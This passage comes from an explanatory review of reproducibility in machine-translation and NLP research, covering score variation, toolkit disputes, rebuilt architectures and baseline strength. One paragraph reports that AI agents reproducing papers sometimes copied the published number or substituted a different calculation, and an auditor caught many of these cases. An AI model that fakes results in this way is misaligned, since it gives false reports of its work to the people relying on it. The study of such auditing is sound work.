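### A measure of the spread

Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. The four teams that repeated the essay-grading paper found similarly large deviations, but only one of them called its reproduction a failure. Belz (2021), in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, proposed replacing the verdict with a number borrowed from the science of measurement. The coefficient of variation expresses the spread of repeated measurements as a percentage of their mean. With a correction for small samples, it is

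CV* = (1 + 1/(4n)) × 100 × s* ÷ m

where n is the number of scores, m their mean and s* an unbiased estimate of their standard deviation. Zero means perfect agreement.

For one version of the essay grader, Belz had eight scores on a scale from 0 to 1: the original 0.726 and repeats of 0.680, 0.680, 0.722, 0.728, 0.680, 0.732 and 0.681. Their mean is 0.704 and their estimated standard deviation (s*) is 0.0261, or 3.70% of the mean. Multiplying that percentage by 33/32, the correction for eight scores, gives a coefficient of variation (CV*) of 3.82. At a BLEU score of 27, the same relative spread would be a standard deviation of about one point.

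Some of the variation came from minor causes. One researcher ran the original code with the original random seed and got 0.680 on a Mac, then 0.722 inside a software container, which fixes the versions of the surrounding programs. Belz therefore recommends first repeating the measurement under identical conditions, to learn how much it varies when nobody has changed anything on purpose.

The measure has spread to translation research. According to *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022), Belz and others later used it to confirm reproducibility problems with BLEU. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) applies the measure to a repeated human evaluation of a tool that detects translation errors.

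Measuring how much of a gain survives requires calculating CV* from the gains themselves. In the invented replication used earlier to explain the surviving share, the new system's two scores have a CV* of 0.35, while the gains of 1.1 and 0.4 points have a CV* of 93.

### Whose fault is a shortfall?

When a second team gets a lower score, the original result may have been wrong or lucky, or the second team may have made a mistake. In one case that Belz and colleagues collected, a reconstruction of Michael Collins's 1999 sentence parser initially made 11% more errors than the published version, but matched it after Collins helped. In another, a team rebuilding a system that finds names in text stayed 20 points below the published accuracy score despite feedback from the system's authors.

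Klein and colleagues, who developed the OpenNMT translation toolkit, disputed two poor results for it. In a 2017 study of training settings, Britz and colleagues listed OpenNMT well behind their own software on newstest2014. The developers of Sockeye, another toolkit, reported a similar deficit on newstest2017. Klein and colleagues then retrained OpenNMT, following the other teams' settings as closely as they could.

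| Test set (English–German) | Rival toolkit | OpenNMT, as rivals reported it | OpenNMT, retrained by its developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| newstest2014 | 22.19 | 19.34 | 23.23 |
| newstest2017 | 25.55 | 22.69 | 25.06 |

Retraining OpenNMT turned its 2.9-point deficit on newstest2014 into a 1.0-point lead, and cut its 2.9-point deficit on newstest2017 to 0.5. Klein and colleagues suspected two causes for the original deficits. By default, OpenNMT discarded training sentences longer than 50 tokens, a limit that is too low when preprocessing splits words into several tokens each. The rivals had also trained OpenNMT with the Adam optimiser, although it generally did better with its default, plain gradient descent with a decaying learning rate.

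The explanation is plausible, but Klein and colleagues did not test it by changing one setting at a time. The lower newstest2014 score, 19.34, also appears in their speed comparison with Nematus, where it belongs to a network with layers of 500 units. The retrained network had layers of 1,024. If Britz and colleagues copied the score from that comparison instead of training OpenNMT themselves, part of the 3.9-point improvement came from using a bigger network.

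Both sides probably share the blame. Klein and colleagues concede that their default settings were not optimal for large-scale systems, and the rival teams had little incentive to look for better ones. The OpenNMT team likewise had little incentive to improve its rivals' results when it retrained its own toolkit and left the competing scores as they were. A reader who saw only the first set of numbers could have credited the difference to better design. Poor default settings do less harm when a replicator trains both the baseline and the new system in one toolkit, because they lower both scores, though perhaps not equally.

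### Released code and AI agents

Most of this evidence is from 2021 or earlier. Authors now release code more often, and AI agents can do much of the work of getting it to run. *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps. Of 742 highlighted papers from ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, 241 had code and some experimental content. The study sampled 50 of these at random and excluded papers with missing materials, excessive computing needs or a dependence on closed models, which left 36.

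The researchers selected 1,463 measurements from the main tables of these 36 papers. Five people, working separately with AI assistance, tried to reproduce each one. A published score counted as compatible if it fell within the range that the five reruns would predict for a new run, with a minimum tolerance of 1%.

| Outcome | Share of measurements |
|---|---|
| Compatible with the published score | 70.3% |
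| Ran, but gave an incompatible score | 12.5% |
| Blocked by missing files, software conflicts or bugs | 12.7% |
| Needed too much computing power or restricted access | 4.4% |

This is far above the 14% in the earlier review, but the two figures aren't comparable, because the review required identical scores and covered many papers without usable code.

Wang and colleagues then gave the 1,029 compatible measurements to four AI models, each working alone from the paper and the released code. The models reproduced 76.4% on average, ranging from 67.6% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 89.2% for Opus 5. In another condition, the models also received a package that an agent had prepared during an earlier attempt, and the average rose to 92.6%. The package contained repaired code, installation instructions, scripts for launching each experiment and a guide to the decisions made in that attempt. With it,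 Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 90.8%, slightly better than the strongest model did without it.

Many of the obstacles were in the authors' releases. In one release, a data-loading script silently assigned all 10,000 validation images to the same class. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the code as released and got an error measure of 8.898, where the paper reported 2.303. With the script repaired, it got 2.288. Someone who stopped at the first result might have wrongly accused the researchers of inventing their number.

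Agents also introduce a problem because they can see the published score they are supposed to reach. In one round of tests, an automated auditor rejected 173 of the 869 matching results that Gemini 3.8 Flash had produced from raw code. The auditor looked for violations such as copying a number instead of measuring it or substituting a different calculation. People who checked a sample of its decisions found that it missed about a fifth of the invalid results and rarely rejected a valid one. A matching score from an agent should therefore come with a record of how the agent obtained it.

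These high success rates apply only to reproduction. Wang and colleagues excluded baselines from their selection, so they checked whether a new method reaches its published score, not whether it beats the alternative by the published margin. A paper with a badly trained baseline could therefore pass every test. In 398 of the 1,029 tasks, the agent only had to run an evaluation, often of a model that the authors had already trained. The same agents could in principle retrain both systems with a different recipe. That would be much more informative, and would take less work now than when Ballier and colleagues spent their limited time getting the annotation software to work.

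Momeni, Sajid and Kiesel (2026), in *From Guidelines to Practice*, watched 47 sessions in which participants tried to run published methods from computational social science. Participants succeeded most often and finished fastest when they had both carefully edited documentation and a ready-made software environment. They often solved problems by asking AI tools. The groups worked with different repositories, so some of the difference may be due to easier tasks.

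### Results from closed language models

Released code is of limited use when the translations come from a language model that runs only on a company's servers. Researchers can't inspect or store such a model, and the company can change or withdraw it. Herserant and Guigue warn that withdrawing a model such as GPT-3 can make later reproduction impossible. They also cite research in which repeated requests with the same settings produced different answers, so even a model that is still available may not return the same translations.

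Herserant and Guigue's own experiments suggest that results can change when a replicator has to use a substitute model. They tested G-Eval, a method in which a language model such as GPT-4 grades summaries, with two openly available models. In the published results they used for comparison, G-Eval's fluency grades had a correlation of 0.44 with human ratings. With the substitute models, the correlations were −0.01 and −0.07, so the fluency grades were useless. For factual consistency, one substitute did better than the published result, with a correlation of 0.62 instead of 0.44. Prompts and software versions may also have differed, so the change of model may not fully explain these differences.

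No comparable measurement seems to exist for translation, although most entries to WMT's 2025 competition used language models. *ReproBridge* doesn't provide one, since Wang and colleagues dropped the four of their 50 sampled papers that needed access to closed models.

If the original team saved its translations, others can rescore them even after the model is no longer available. This checks the published score, but not whether the system would produce equally good translations again. Other teams can also still try to replicate the gain on a current model. For example, if a paper reports that a change to the prompt added one BLEU point with a model that has since been withdrawn, another team can test a current model with and without the change and calculate the surviving share. If the gain is smaller, they can't use the old model to find out whether the technique suited only that model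 or never worked as well as the paper claimed.

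## Do new architectures keep their lead when others rebuild them?

The Transformer kept almost all of its lead over convolutional networks when another team trained both in one framework. It lost its lead over recurrent networks when the same team redesigned a recurrent network and trained it with the Transformer's techniques. Later variants of the Transformer have mostly kept less of their lead. In the largest rebuild, of 51 modified versions, the best beat the standard Transformer by half a BLEU point on English–German, and most scored below it.

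### A recurrent network with the Transformer's techniques

To find out whether the Transformer's techniques would also help older networks, Chen and colleagues implemented the competing architectures in the same framework and used the same preprocessed data and scoring method for all of them. They also built an improved recurrent network, RNMT+, starting from Google's 2016 system. These are their scores on newstest2014:

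| System | English–German | English–French |
|---|---|---|
| Google's 2016 recurrent system (copied score) | 24.67 | 38.95 |
| Convolutional network | 25.01 | 39.49 |
| Transformer, base | 27.26 | 39.43 |
| Transformer, big | 27.94 | 40.73 |
| RNMT+ | 28.49 | 41.00 |

In Chen and colleagues' replication, the big Transformer led the convolutional network by 2.9 points on English–German, or 92% of the original paper's 3.2-point lead over a score copied from another paper. The base model's lead grew slightly, from 2.1 points to 2.25. On English–French, the big model's lead more than doubled, from 0.5 to 1.2 points, but that comparison is less fair because the convolutional network took 438 hours to train and Chen and colleagues therefore didn't tune it further.

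The big Transformer leads the older recurrent Google system by more than three points on English–German, but it trails RNMT+, a newer recurrent model, by 0.55 points on that pair and by 0.27 on English–French. The three-point lead therefore greatly overstates the gain from replacing recurrence with attention.

RNMT+ borrowed several techniques from the Transformer and its training recipe. Multi-head attention computes several sets of attention weights in parallel. Layer normalisation rescales the values inside the network to keep them in a steady range. In synchronous training, the processors pool their results before each model update, whereas Google's 2016 team had let each processor update the model at its own pace. Chen and colleagues removed these techniques and label smoothing one at a time from both RNMT+ and the Transformer, and retrained the models on English–French.

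| Technique removed | RNMT+ | Transformer, big |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.00 | 40.73 |
| Label smoothing | 40.33 (−0.67) | 40.49 (−0.24) |
| Multi-head attention | 40.44 (−0.56) | 39.83 (−0.90) |
| Synchronous training | 39.68 (−1.32) | Training failed |
| Layer normalisation | Training failed | Training failed |

Removing synchronous training lowers RNMT+'s score by 1.32 points, almost two-thirds of its 2.05-point lead over the older system on this language pair. The three measured losses for RNMT+ add up to 2.55 points, more than the entire lead. The techniques evidently depend on one another, so these figures can't be used to divide the improvement into shares. The effects also differ between the two models. Label smoothing improved the recurrent network's score by nearly three times as much as the Transformer's, so even a shared training recipe can help one architecture more than another.

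RNMT+ also has a different architecture from its predecessor. Google's 2016 encoder had one layer that read the sentence in both directions and seven that read it in one direction. The RNMT+ encoder has six layers that all read in both directions, and its decoder uses the attention result in more places. Chen and colleagues did not undo these changes in their ablations, so their 3.8-point improvement on English–German combines a better recipe with a better design. It also includes any differences between the two teams' data and training, because the 24.67 baseline is the best score without reinforcement learning in Google's 2016 paper.

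RNMT+ and the rebuilt Transformer are easier to compare because one team trained both, but each score comes from a single training run. The team evaluated each model every 30 minutes and averaged 21 consecutive scores. The reported spreads of 0.05 to 0.19 points measure how much the scores fluctuated late in one run, and a new random seed could change a score by more. On English–German, RNMT+ also took about 1.7 times as much processor time to train as the big Transformer (40 hours on 32 graphics processors, compared with 48 hours on 16).

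### Why the rebuilt Transformer scored lower

Chen and colleagues' big Transformer scored 27.94 on English–German, while the original paper reported 28.4. They gave four reasons for scoring lower than that paper:

- They averaged the test scores from 21 evaluations instead of scoring one final model.
- They did not use checkpoint averaging, which combines the weights that a model had at several points in training.
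- They did not post-process the output, for example by normalising punctuation.
- The original team's scoring script tokenised the text again.

They measured only the effect of post-processing, which raised BLEU by about 0.6 points. That gain is larger than the shortfall on English–German and slightly larger than RNMT+'s lead over the Transformer.

The rebuilt big model was also larger than the original, with 375 million parameters compared with 213 million, largely because Chen and colleagues made some of its inner layers twice as wide. Even so, moving from the base model to the big one gained only 0.68 points in the rebuild, compared with 1.1 in the original paper, so 62% of the gain survived by that measure.

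This replication was not fully independent. All the authors worked at Google, and they included members of the teams behind both the Transformer and the 2016 recurrent system. That made poor reconstructions of either model less likely, but the result doesn't show how well outsiders would have done.

Chen and colleagues also combined parts of the two architectures. A Transformer encoder with an RNMT+ decoder scored 41.12 on English–French, while the reverse combination scored 39.92. They concluded that the Transformer is the better encoder and the recurrent network the better decoder. The claim about the encoder is poorly supported, because replacing the recurrent encoder with a Transformer one gained only 0.12 points. Their best English–German system ran both kinds of encoder in parallel and scored 28.84.

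### Fifty-one modified Transformers

Researchers published many improvements to the Transformer after 2017, but few practitioners adopted them. Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021) investigated why in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* They implemented a large selection of these changes in one Google codebase, Mesh TensorFlow, and trained each variant on English–German translation with the same settings. They usually matched the number of parameters or operations to the baseline. In separate experiments, they tested the variants on language understanding, summarisation and question answering.

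The replication's baseline, a lightly modernised Transformer with 223 million parameters, was a fair one. It scored 26.62 on newstest2013, the development set, where the original Transformer paper reported 26.4 for a big model of similar size. A rebuilt version of the base model scored 25.52, compared with 25.8 in the original paper.

Of the 51 modified versions, 20 scored above the baseline and 31 below it. More than half were within 0.3 points of it. The most successful change, a simpler form of layer normalisation called RMS norm, raised the score by 0.52 to 27.14.

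Several of the variants had originally come with claims about English–German:

- So, Liang and Le (2019), in *The Evolved Transformer*, had a program repeatedly alter the Transformer's design and keep the versions that best predicted the development set.
- Wu, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Pay Less Attention with Lightweight and Dynamic Convolutions*, replaced attention within each sentence with weighted averages over a limited window of words. In a lightweight convolution the weights are fixed after training, while in a dynamic one the network predicts them from the current word.
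- Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Transformers*, applied the same layer repeatedly, with a halting mechanism that decides for each word when to stop.
- *Weighted Transformer Network for Machine Translation* (2017) replaced the parallel attention heads with branches whose importance the model learns.

The table compares their first reported gains with the results in the shared codebase. The original gains were measured on newstest2014 and those of the rebuilt versions on newstest2013, so small differences between the columns mean little.

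| Variant | Gain first reported | Measured against | Gain in the rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved Transformer, big | +0.2 | Own Transformer | −0.04 |
| Dynamic convolutions | +0.4 | Copied score | −9.59 |
| Lightweight convolutions | −0.4 | Copied score | −1.89 |
| Universal Transformer | +0.9 | A standard Transformer | −2.71 |
| Weighted Transformer | +0.5 | Best published score | −0.32 |

None of the four positive gains survived, but the size of the failure varies, and so does what it says about the original claim.

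The Evolved Transformer lost the least, and its original evidence was the most careful. In the original paper, So and colleagues trained each model at least ten times and compared it with their own Transformer at five sizes. The gain was 0.7 points for a very small model with 7 million parameters, 0.5 at base size and 0.2 at big size. The version that Fedus and colleagues built had 217 million parameters, so its loss of 0.04 points should be compared with the gain at big size. The difference between those two results could easily be chance.

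The gain was already fragile in So and colleagues' own results. When they moved to hardware that processed twice as much data in each training step, the base-size gain fell from 0.5 to 0.2 because the ordinary Transformer improved more than the evolved one. The headline score of 29.8 came from a deeper model. They trained it three times, chose the best run on the development set and averaged its last 20 checkpoints. That score was 0.1 above the previous record, held by dynamic convolutions.

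*Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) lists 27.7 for the Transformer and 28.2 for the Evolved Transformer on newstest2014. Both scores are identical to So and colleagues' base-size results, so they were almost certainly copied and don't independently confirm the half-point gain.

The original evidence for dynamic convolutions on English–German was weaker than it looked. The record score of 29.7 on newstest2014 was compared with a 29.3 copied from earlier work. When Wu and colleagues trained their own Transformer, the two systems tied at 26.9 on newstest2013, averaged over three random seeds, so a replication had no gain over their own baseline to confirm. The convolutions did run 20% faster, and on Chinese–English they scored 0.6 points higher than the team's own baseline.

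Dynamic convolutions scored 17.03 in the rebuild, far below even a tie. Fedus and colleagues used a window of nine words in every layer, while the original windows widened from three words in the lowest layer to 31 in the upper ones. This difference is unlikely to explain the low score, because a related convolutional network in the original paper scored 26.1 with three-word windows throughout and only 26.4 with wider ones. The simpler lightweight convolutions also scored 24.73 in the rebuild. The 17.03 looks more like the result of a failed training run or a programming error than a fair measure of dynamic convolutions.

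Reusing one layer left the Universal Transformer with 84 million parameters, an obvious disadvantage in size. It still performed almost four times as many operations as the baseline, but Fedus and colleagues judged that shrinking it further to match would have been unfair. The Weighted Transformer was originally promoted as achieving comparable quality with much less computation, but in the rebuild it needed six times as many operations as the baseline and trained at a sixth of the speed.

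### Which changes helped

Fedus and colleagues sorted the successful changes into small adjustments, changes that added parameters or computation, and ideas first developed in the codebase they were using. The small adjustments are the most convincing for translation. Besides RMS norm, four of the five gated activation functions they tried gained 0.25 to 0.50 points. These functions let one part of a layer control how much of another part passes through.

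Two designs that use only part of the network for each word gained 0.32 and 0.19 points, but they had about three and five times as many parameters as the baseline. Both came from the same codebase, so the effect of the codebase is hard to separate from the effect of size.

A third design from that codebase, Synthesizer, replaces or supplements ordinary attention with weights that don't depend on comparing pairs of words. Its seven versions ranged from 0.23 points below the baseline to 0.09 above it. Some versions did noticeably better on the other tasks, so the suspicion that ideas work best in the code where they originated is based mainly on those tasks.

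Chance could have produced gains almost as large as the best ones here. Scores for Wu and colleagues' systems on the same development set typically had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points across three seeds. If all 51 changes were useless and scores varied that much, the highest score would be expected to be about 0.45 points above the average. Fedus and colleagues give only one BLEU score for each variant, so the translation results can't show which small gains are real. Other evidence supports RMS norm and most of the gated functions, which also improved predictions of web text, where five repeated runs differed very little. RMS norm and one of the gated functions, SwiGLU, later became common in large language models.

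### Did the variants get a fair chance?

Keeping the training settings fixed may have favoured the baseline. Researchers had spent years finding settings that suit the standard Transformer, and a different network may need others. For example, So and colleagues found that the Evolved Transformer and the ordinary Transformer worked best with different schedules for lowering the learning rate. Fedus and colleagues made an exception for two families of variants, which learned much better with a different optimiser.

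They defended the fixed settings by arguing that a useful improvement should not need much tuning. That is a reasonable standard for deciding what to adopt, but it doesn't settle whether an architecture can do better with settings that suit it. They also argued that if settings mattered so much, the fixed ones should have happened to suit at least a few variants. This is less persuasive, because settings chosen for the baseline would tend to hold back all the variants.

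They also tested the objection on one variant, the Universal Transformer, by trying 25 configurations that varied the number of times the layer repeats, parts of its internal design, the model's size and the learning-rate schedule. They judged each by its loss on web text, a measure of prediction error, after an eighth of the usual pre-training. Only two configurations improved on the original configuration's loss of 2.40. The best reached 2.265, still above the baseline's 2.182.

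Tuning closed 62% of the difference. But the better configurations used two repetitions instead of 16 and made the model slightly larger, which removes most of what makes it a Universal Transformer. The search didn't measure BLEU, so nobody knows how much of the 2.71-point translation deficit it would have recovered. The search also doesn't show how the other variants would have responded to tuning.

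To check for programming errors, the team asked the original developers of 12 techniques to review the new implementations. Developers of six techniques replied, and all of them confirmed that the code was correct. This makes a widespread misunderstanding of the methods unlikely, but the other six implementations could still contain errors. Developers who approved the code also did not necessarily approve settings such as the learning rate or window width.

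The results are therefore good evidence that published gains rarely carry over to a new codebase without further work, but weaker evidence against any single architecture. Fedus and colleagues recommend trying a new idea in several unrelated codebases and reporting the mean and standard deviation of repeated runs, both of which would have improved their own translation comparison.

More recent work on reasoning supports some of their doubts about the Universal Transformer. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) describes a general trend of keeping the repeated layer and dropping the halting mechanism. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) tested a version with the halting mechanism on the task of deciding whether one point in a network can be reached from another. The model barely increased its computation for longer routes, and from eight steps onwards it did no better than guessing.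 The repeated layer has fared better. According to research from 2025 quoted in *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, a few layers applied several times can nearly match a much deeper network on problems such as addition. Neither finding shows how well the architecture would perform on translation today.

### A claim of equal quality

One modified Transformer, the average attention network, has held up well in other teams' code. It replaces part of the decoder's attention with a plain average over the words already written. Its authors claimed only that it made translation faster, and in the original paper it tied with their own Transformer in translation quality.

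Wu and colleagues rebuilt it with a big Transformer and got 26.8 on newstest2013, compared with 26.9 for ordinary attention. Schmidt and colleagues added it to a different Transformer, and the score on newstest2014 stayed at 26.7. The three teams used different models and recipes, and all found essentially no loss of quality.

The increase in speed depended much more on the implementation. Wu and colleagues' base-size version translated 129 sentences a second, while the original paper reported 20. In Schmidt and colleagues' system, which already had a small decoder, the change cut the time per sentence on a graphics processor by only a tenth. When Wu and colleagues used plain averages in the encoder as well, the score fell to 22.5.

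### Translating all the words at once

Most translation systems are autoregressive, meaning that they choose each word in the light of the words they have already written. For a translation with words w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, the model calculates

P(translation | source) = P(w₁ | source) × P(w₂ | w₁, source) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂, source) × …

A non-autoregressive system drops the dependence on earlier words:

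P(translation | source) = P(w₁ | source) × P(w₂ | source) × P(w₃ | source) × …

A non-autoregressive model can produce all the words of a translation at the same time, which is much faster on a graphics processor, but the words may not fit together. "Thank you" can be "Vielen Dank" or "Danke schön" in German, and a system that picks each word separately might write "Vielen schön". Developers reduce this problem with distillation. They train an autoregressive "teacher", then replace the human translations in the training data with its output, which is more uniform.

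Published results suggested that non-autoregressive systems were approaching autoregressive quality while staying many times faster. Schmidt and colleagues rebuilt several of these systems in fairseq, an open-source toolkit, and scored them with SacreBLEU. They wanted to know how much each technique adds when all systems share the same code.

One technique, the Glancing Transformer (GLAT), gives the decoder some of the correct words during training, and gives fewer as the model makes fewer mistakes. Another, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), gives the model about twice as many output positions as there are source words and lets it leave some blank. The system then merges neighbouring repetitions and deletes the blanks, so "the the [blank] cat cat sat" becomes "the cat sat". This way, the model doesn't have to predict the length of the translation in advance.

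Schmidt and colleagues added GLAT both to a plain non-autoregressive model and to one that already used CTC.

| Direction | GLAT added to the plain model | GLAT added to the CTC model |
|---|---|---|
| English–German | 21.2 to 24.1 (+2.9) | 25.5 to 25.7 (+0.2) |
| German–English | 26.7 to 28.9 (+2.2) | 29.8 to 30.4 (+0.6) |
| English–Romanian | 19.3 to 21.3 (+2.0) | 23.0 to 23.2 (+0.2) |
| Romanian–English | 27.4 to 29.4 (+2.0) | 32.3 to 32.8 (+0.5) |

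Across the four directions, GLAT's gains add up to 9.1 points on the plain model and 1.5 on the stronger CTC model, so 16% of the benefit remains. GLAT and CTC probably overlap, since both help to prevent repeated and mismatched words. A paper that tested GLAT only on the plain model could accurately report a gain of nearly three points, but adding GLAT to a CTC system would improve English–German very little.

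Even the 0.2 gain is uncertain. Schmidt and colleagues found it statistically significant on the test sentences, but what appears to be the same CTC model scores 25.5, 25.6 and 25.8 in different experiments in their paper, and that 0.3 range is larger than the gain.

Many systems start the decoder with copies of the source words' vectors, and researchers generally believed that this helps. When Schmidt and colleagues tested it, the simplest form of copying lowered the English–German score by 0.9 points for the plain model, 4.6 with GLAT and 2.1 with CTC. A more elaborate form raised the plain model's score by 0.7 points but lowered the CTC model's by 0.5. They warn that researchers often tune such details only for their own proposed method, then credit the method with the whole improvement.

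Faulty scoring had made some earlier systems look even better. In one case, placeholders had replaced the German quotation marks in the reference. Inconsistent scoring could move results by 1.7 points, more than eight times the English–German gain from adding GLAT to the CTC model.

### The speed advantage also shrank

Researchers had often measured the speed of non-autoregressive systems against slow autoregressive ones. In a comparison that Wu and colleagues compiled in 2019, the autoregressive baselines from three such papers translated between 1.3 and 2.5 sentences a second. Wu and colleagues' own autoregressive network, with its decoder reduced to one layer, translated 15.2 and scored 26.1 on newstest2014. The early non-autoregressive systems they listed mostly scored between 14 and 22. The systems ran on different hardware, but Wu and colleagues expected that to matter little when sentences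 were translated one at a time.

Schmidt and colleagues built a faster baseline for a more direct test. They moved most of the Transformer's layers from the decoder, which runs once for every word, to the encoder, which runs once per sentence. They also used average attention and restricted the decoder to a short list of likely words. The resulting system scored 26.7 on English–German, compared with 26.8 for the standard Transformer that served as its teacher.

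| System | Time per sentence, graphics processor | Time per sentence, ordinary processor |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Transformer with beam search | 213 ms | 1,272 ms |
| Faster autoregressive baseline | 83 ms | 188 ms |
| CTC with GLAT and the same speed techniques | 12 ms | 73 ms |

The non-autoregressive system is about 18 times as fast as the standard Transformer on both GPUs and CPUs. Compared with the faster baseline, it is seven times as fast on a GPU and 2.6 times as fast on a CPU. That is still a useful advantage, but on CPUs most of the apparent speed-up came from the choice of baseline.

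Systems with equal BLEU scores also differed in quality. From German into English, the best autoregressive and non-autoregressive systems had the same BLEU score, but professional translators rated the autoregressive output 1.1 points higher on a 100-point scale. From English into German, the autoregressive system scored 0.9 BLEU points higher, and the translators rated it 7.5 points higher.

### Larger models and more data

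Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Non-Autoregressive Translation at Scale*, rebuilt GLAT and Mask-Predict, which writes a full draft and then revises it over several passes. They trained larger versions of both on about ten times as much data. On WMT's 2020 English–German task, their larger Mask-Predict model scored 32.9, half a point more than the autoregressive teacher whose output it had learned from.

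This lead also depended on the training recipe. The teacher had been trained on the original human translations. When Wang and colleagues trained an autoregressive model of the same size on the distilled data instead, it scored 34.0, and the lead of 0.5 points became a deficit of 1.1. The larger Mask-Predict model also translated large batches of text at only 55% of the smaller version's speed.

These systems also relied on distillation from an autoregressive teacher. Without it, base-size GLAT fell from 30.6 to 24.0 on the 2020 task, and from 26.2 to 19.3 on newstest2014. A company using one would first have to train a good autoregressive system, then translate the training data with it. This may help explain why the approach has not displaced ordinary decoding. According to *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, published this year, standard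 beam search is still the predominant method in production translation systems.

### Rebuilding from the paper alone

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of translation architectures in 2025 or 2026 on the scale of the one by Fedus and colleagues. Automated tools could make such a comparison possible with much less work, but they have to rely on incomplete descriptions. *Paper2Code* (2025) presents PaperCoder, a system that turns machine-learning papers into code. Its plan for rebuilding the original Transformer correctly includes the base model's 100,000 training steps and the averaging of its last five checkpoints. The plan also lists gradient clipping, which limits unusually large updates during training, as unspecified in the paper and leaves the choice to the programmer.

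Chen and colleagues stabilised RNMT+ with a form of gradient clipping. They also found the order of operations inside each Transformer layer very important, and followed the latest public code, which normalises the values before each operation, whereas the original 2017 paper normalised them afterwards. By 2021, according to Fedus and colleagues, all current implementations had adopted the newer order because it trains more effectively. A tool that followed the 2017 paper exactly would build an older, harder-to-train Transformer than either study used, so a new architecture could beat it more easily.

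## Do published techniques still help on stronger baselines, and for the stated reason?

A weak baseline can exaggerate the gain from a small addition to a network, just as it does for a new architecture. *Stronger Baselines for Trustable Results in Neural Machine Translation* (Denkowski and Neubig, 2017) measured this effect by adding four published techniques to a basic recurrent system and then to progressively better versions of it. All four raised BLEU on the basic system. On the strongest version, only one still helped in both language pairs, and in one pair it added only 0.1 points.

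### Four techniques on five baselines

The basic system was a recurrent network with attention and a vocabulary of 50,000 whole words. Denkowski and Neubig strengthened it in three ways. They split rarer words into fragments, which lets the network assemble words outside its vocabulary. They also trained in rounds, halving the optimiser's step size whenever progress stopped and restarting from the best model so far, a procedure called annealing. Finally, they combined three separately trained models into an ensemble.

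They tested these techniques:

- Dropout, in a version designed for recurrent networks.
- Lexicon bias, which uses a word-translation table learned from the same training data to adjust the probabilities of output words.
- Pre-translation, which gives the network a draft by an older phrase-based system along with the source sentence.
- Data bootstrapping, which extracts matching phrases from the training sentences and adds them as extra examples.

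The table shows each baseline's score and how much each technique added to it. Because pre-translation makes the input much longer, Denkowski and Neubig used it only with word fragments.

| | Basic system | Word fragments | Annealing | Both | Both, as an ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–French baseline | 33.2 | 33.7 | 33.6 | 34.8 | 37.3 |
| Dropout | +0.7 | +0.2 | +0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
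| Lexicon bias | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Pre-translation | | +0.3 | | +0.1 | −0.7 |
| Data bootstrapping | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.8 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Czech–English baseline | 20.2 | 22.1 | 21.0 | 23.0 | 25.5 |
| Dropout | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Lexicon bias | +0.5 | +0.4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Pre-translation | | +1.0 | | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| Data bootstrapping | +0.5 | +1.1 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.7 |

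The eight gains add up to 4.6 points on the weakest baseline available for each technique, 2.1 points (46% of that) on the best single model, and 0.4 points (9%) on the ensemble. In Czech–English, about half of the total gain remains on the ensemble, while in English–French the techniques' combined effect is negative.

These shares are based on the gains Denkowski and Neubig measured over their own basic system, and the original papers used other data. The test sets are TED talks, and the systems had 220,400 training pairs for English–French and 114,390 for Czech–English. WMT's German and French training sets are at least 20 times larger, so the same techniques could behave differently there. Each single-model score is an average over three runs, but each ensemble score comes from one combination of three models, so a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 points in the last column could be due to chance.

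Denkowski and Neubig also changed two of the techniques. They interleaved the phrase-based draft with the source words, and they used a phrase-based system to choose better phrases for bootstrapping. So the one technique that helped everywhere was partly their own, and the original version might have done worse.

### Why the gains don't add up

Several of these techniques fix the same weakness. A network with a vocabulary of whole words handles rare words badly, and both word fragments and a translation table help with them. Suppose a system gets 100 rare words wrong, and either method alone would correct 60. If the two methods' successes were independent, the table would still correct 24 of the 40 errors that the fragments leave. If both methods mostly correct the same words, the table might correct only five. The table also introduces errors, and if it corrects five words but spoils ten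 that the improved network got right, adding it makes the translation worse.

The Czech–English results suggest that poor training was an even bigger reason why lexicon bias had helped. The technique still raised the score by 0.4 points with word fragments alone, but lowered it by 0.4 with annealing alone. Denkowski and Neubig argue that a badly trained network benefits from the information a better-trained model provides, while a well-trained network has to learn to override it.

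Dropout follows a different pattern because it reduces overfitting, the tendency of a network to memorise its training examples. In English–French, it added 0.9 points to the annealed whole-word system but took away 0.1 once the system also used word fragments. The network sees each fragment more often than it sees each whole word, so it is less likely to memorise its examples. Czech–English has half as much training data, and dropout kept its whole gain there.

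Ensembling hurt pre-translation the most. An ensemble works best when its members make different mistakes, and giving them all the same draft translation makes them more alike.

Because of reversals like these, Denkowski and Neubig recommend testing new techniques on systems at least as strong as their final one.

### When the gain survives but the explanation doesn't

A strong baseline shows whether a technique still helps. It doesn't show why, and papers usually claim to know. A claim such as "our model translates better because it reads the previous sentence" needs a control condition, a version of the system that keeps everything except the supposed active ingredient. In this case, the control could have the same additional network but read an irrelevant sentence. The total gain then splits into two parts:

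total gain = (full version − control) + (control − baseline)

Only the first part supports the explanation. Suppose a paper reports a gain of 1.0 points, and a replication gets 27.0 for the baseline, 27.8 for the full version and 27.7 for the control. The surviving share is 80%, but the ingredient in the paper's title accounts for only 0.1 of the 0.8 points gained in the replication. Researchers have run controls like this for several well-known techniques, and the results undermined some of the explanations.

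### Reinforcement learning with a meaningless reward

Ordinary training teaches a translation model to predict each word of a human translation from the words before it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own translations and receives a reward for each, often its BLEU score. The simplest method draws a translation y at random from the model's own probabilities and then changes the model's parameters by

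change ∝ reward(y) × gradient of log P(y | source)

This makes the translation more probable, and more so when the reward is higher. The approach is appealing because it optimizes the system directly for the measure researchers will use to judge it.

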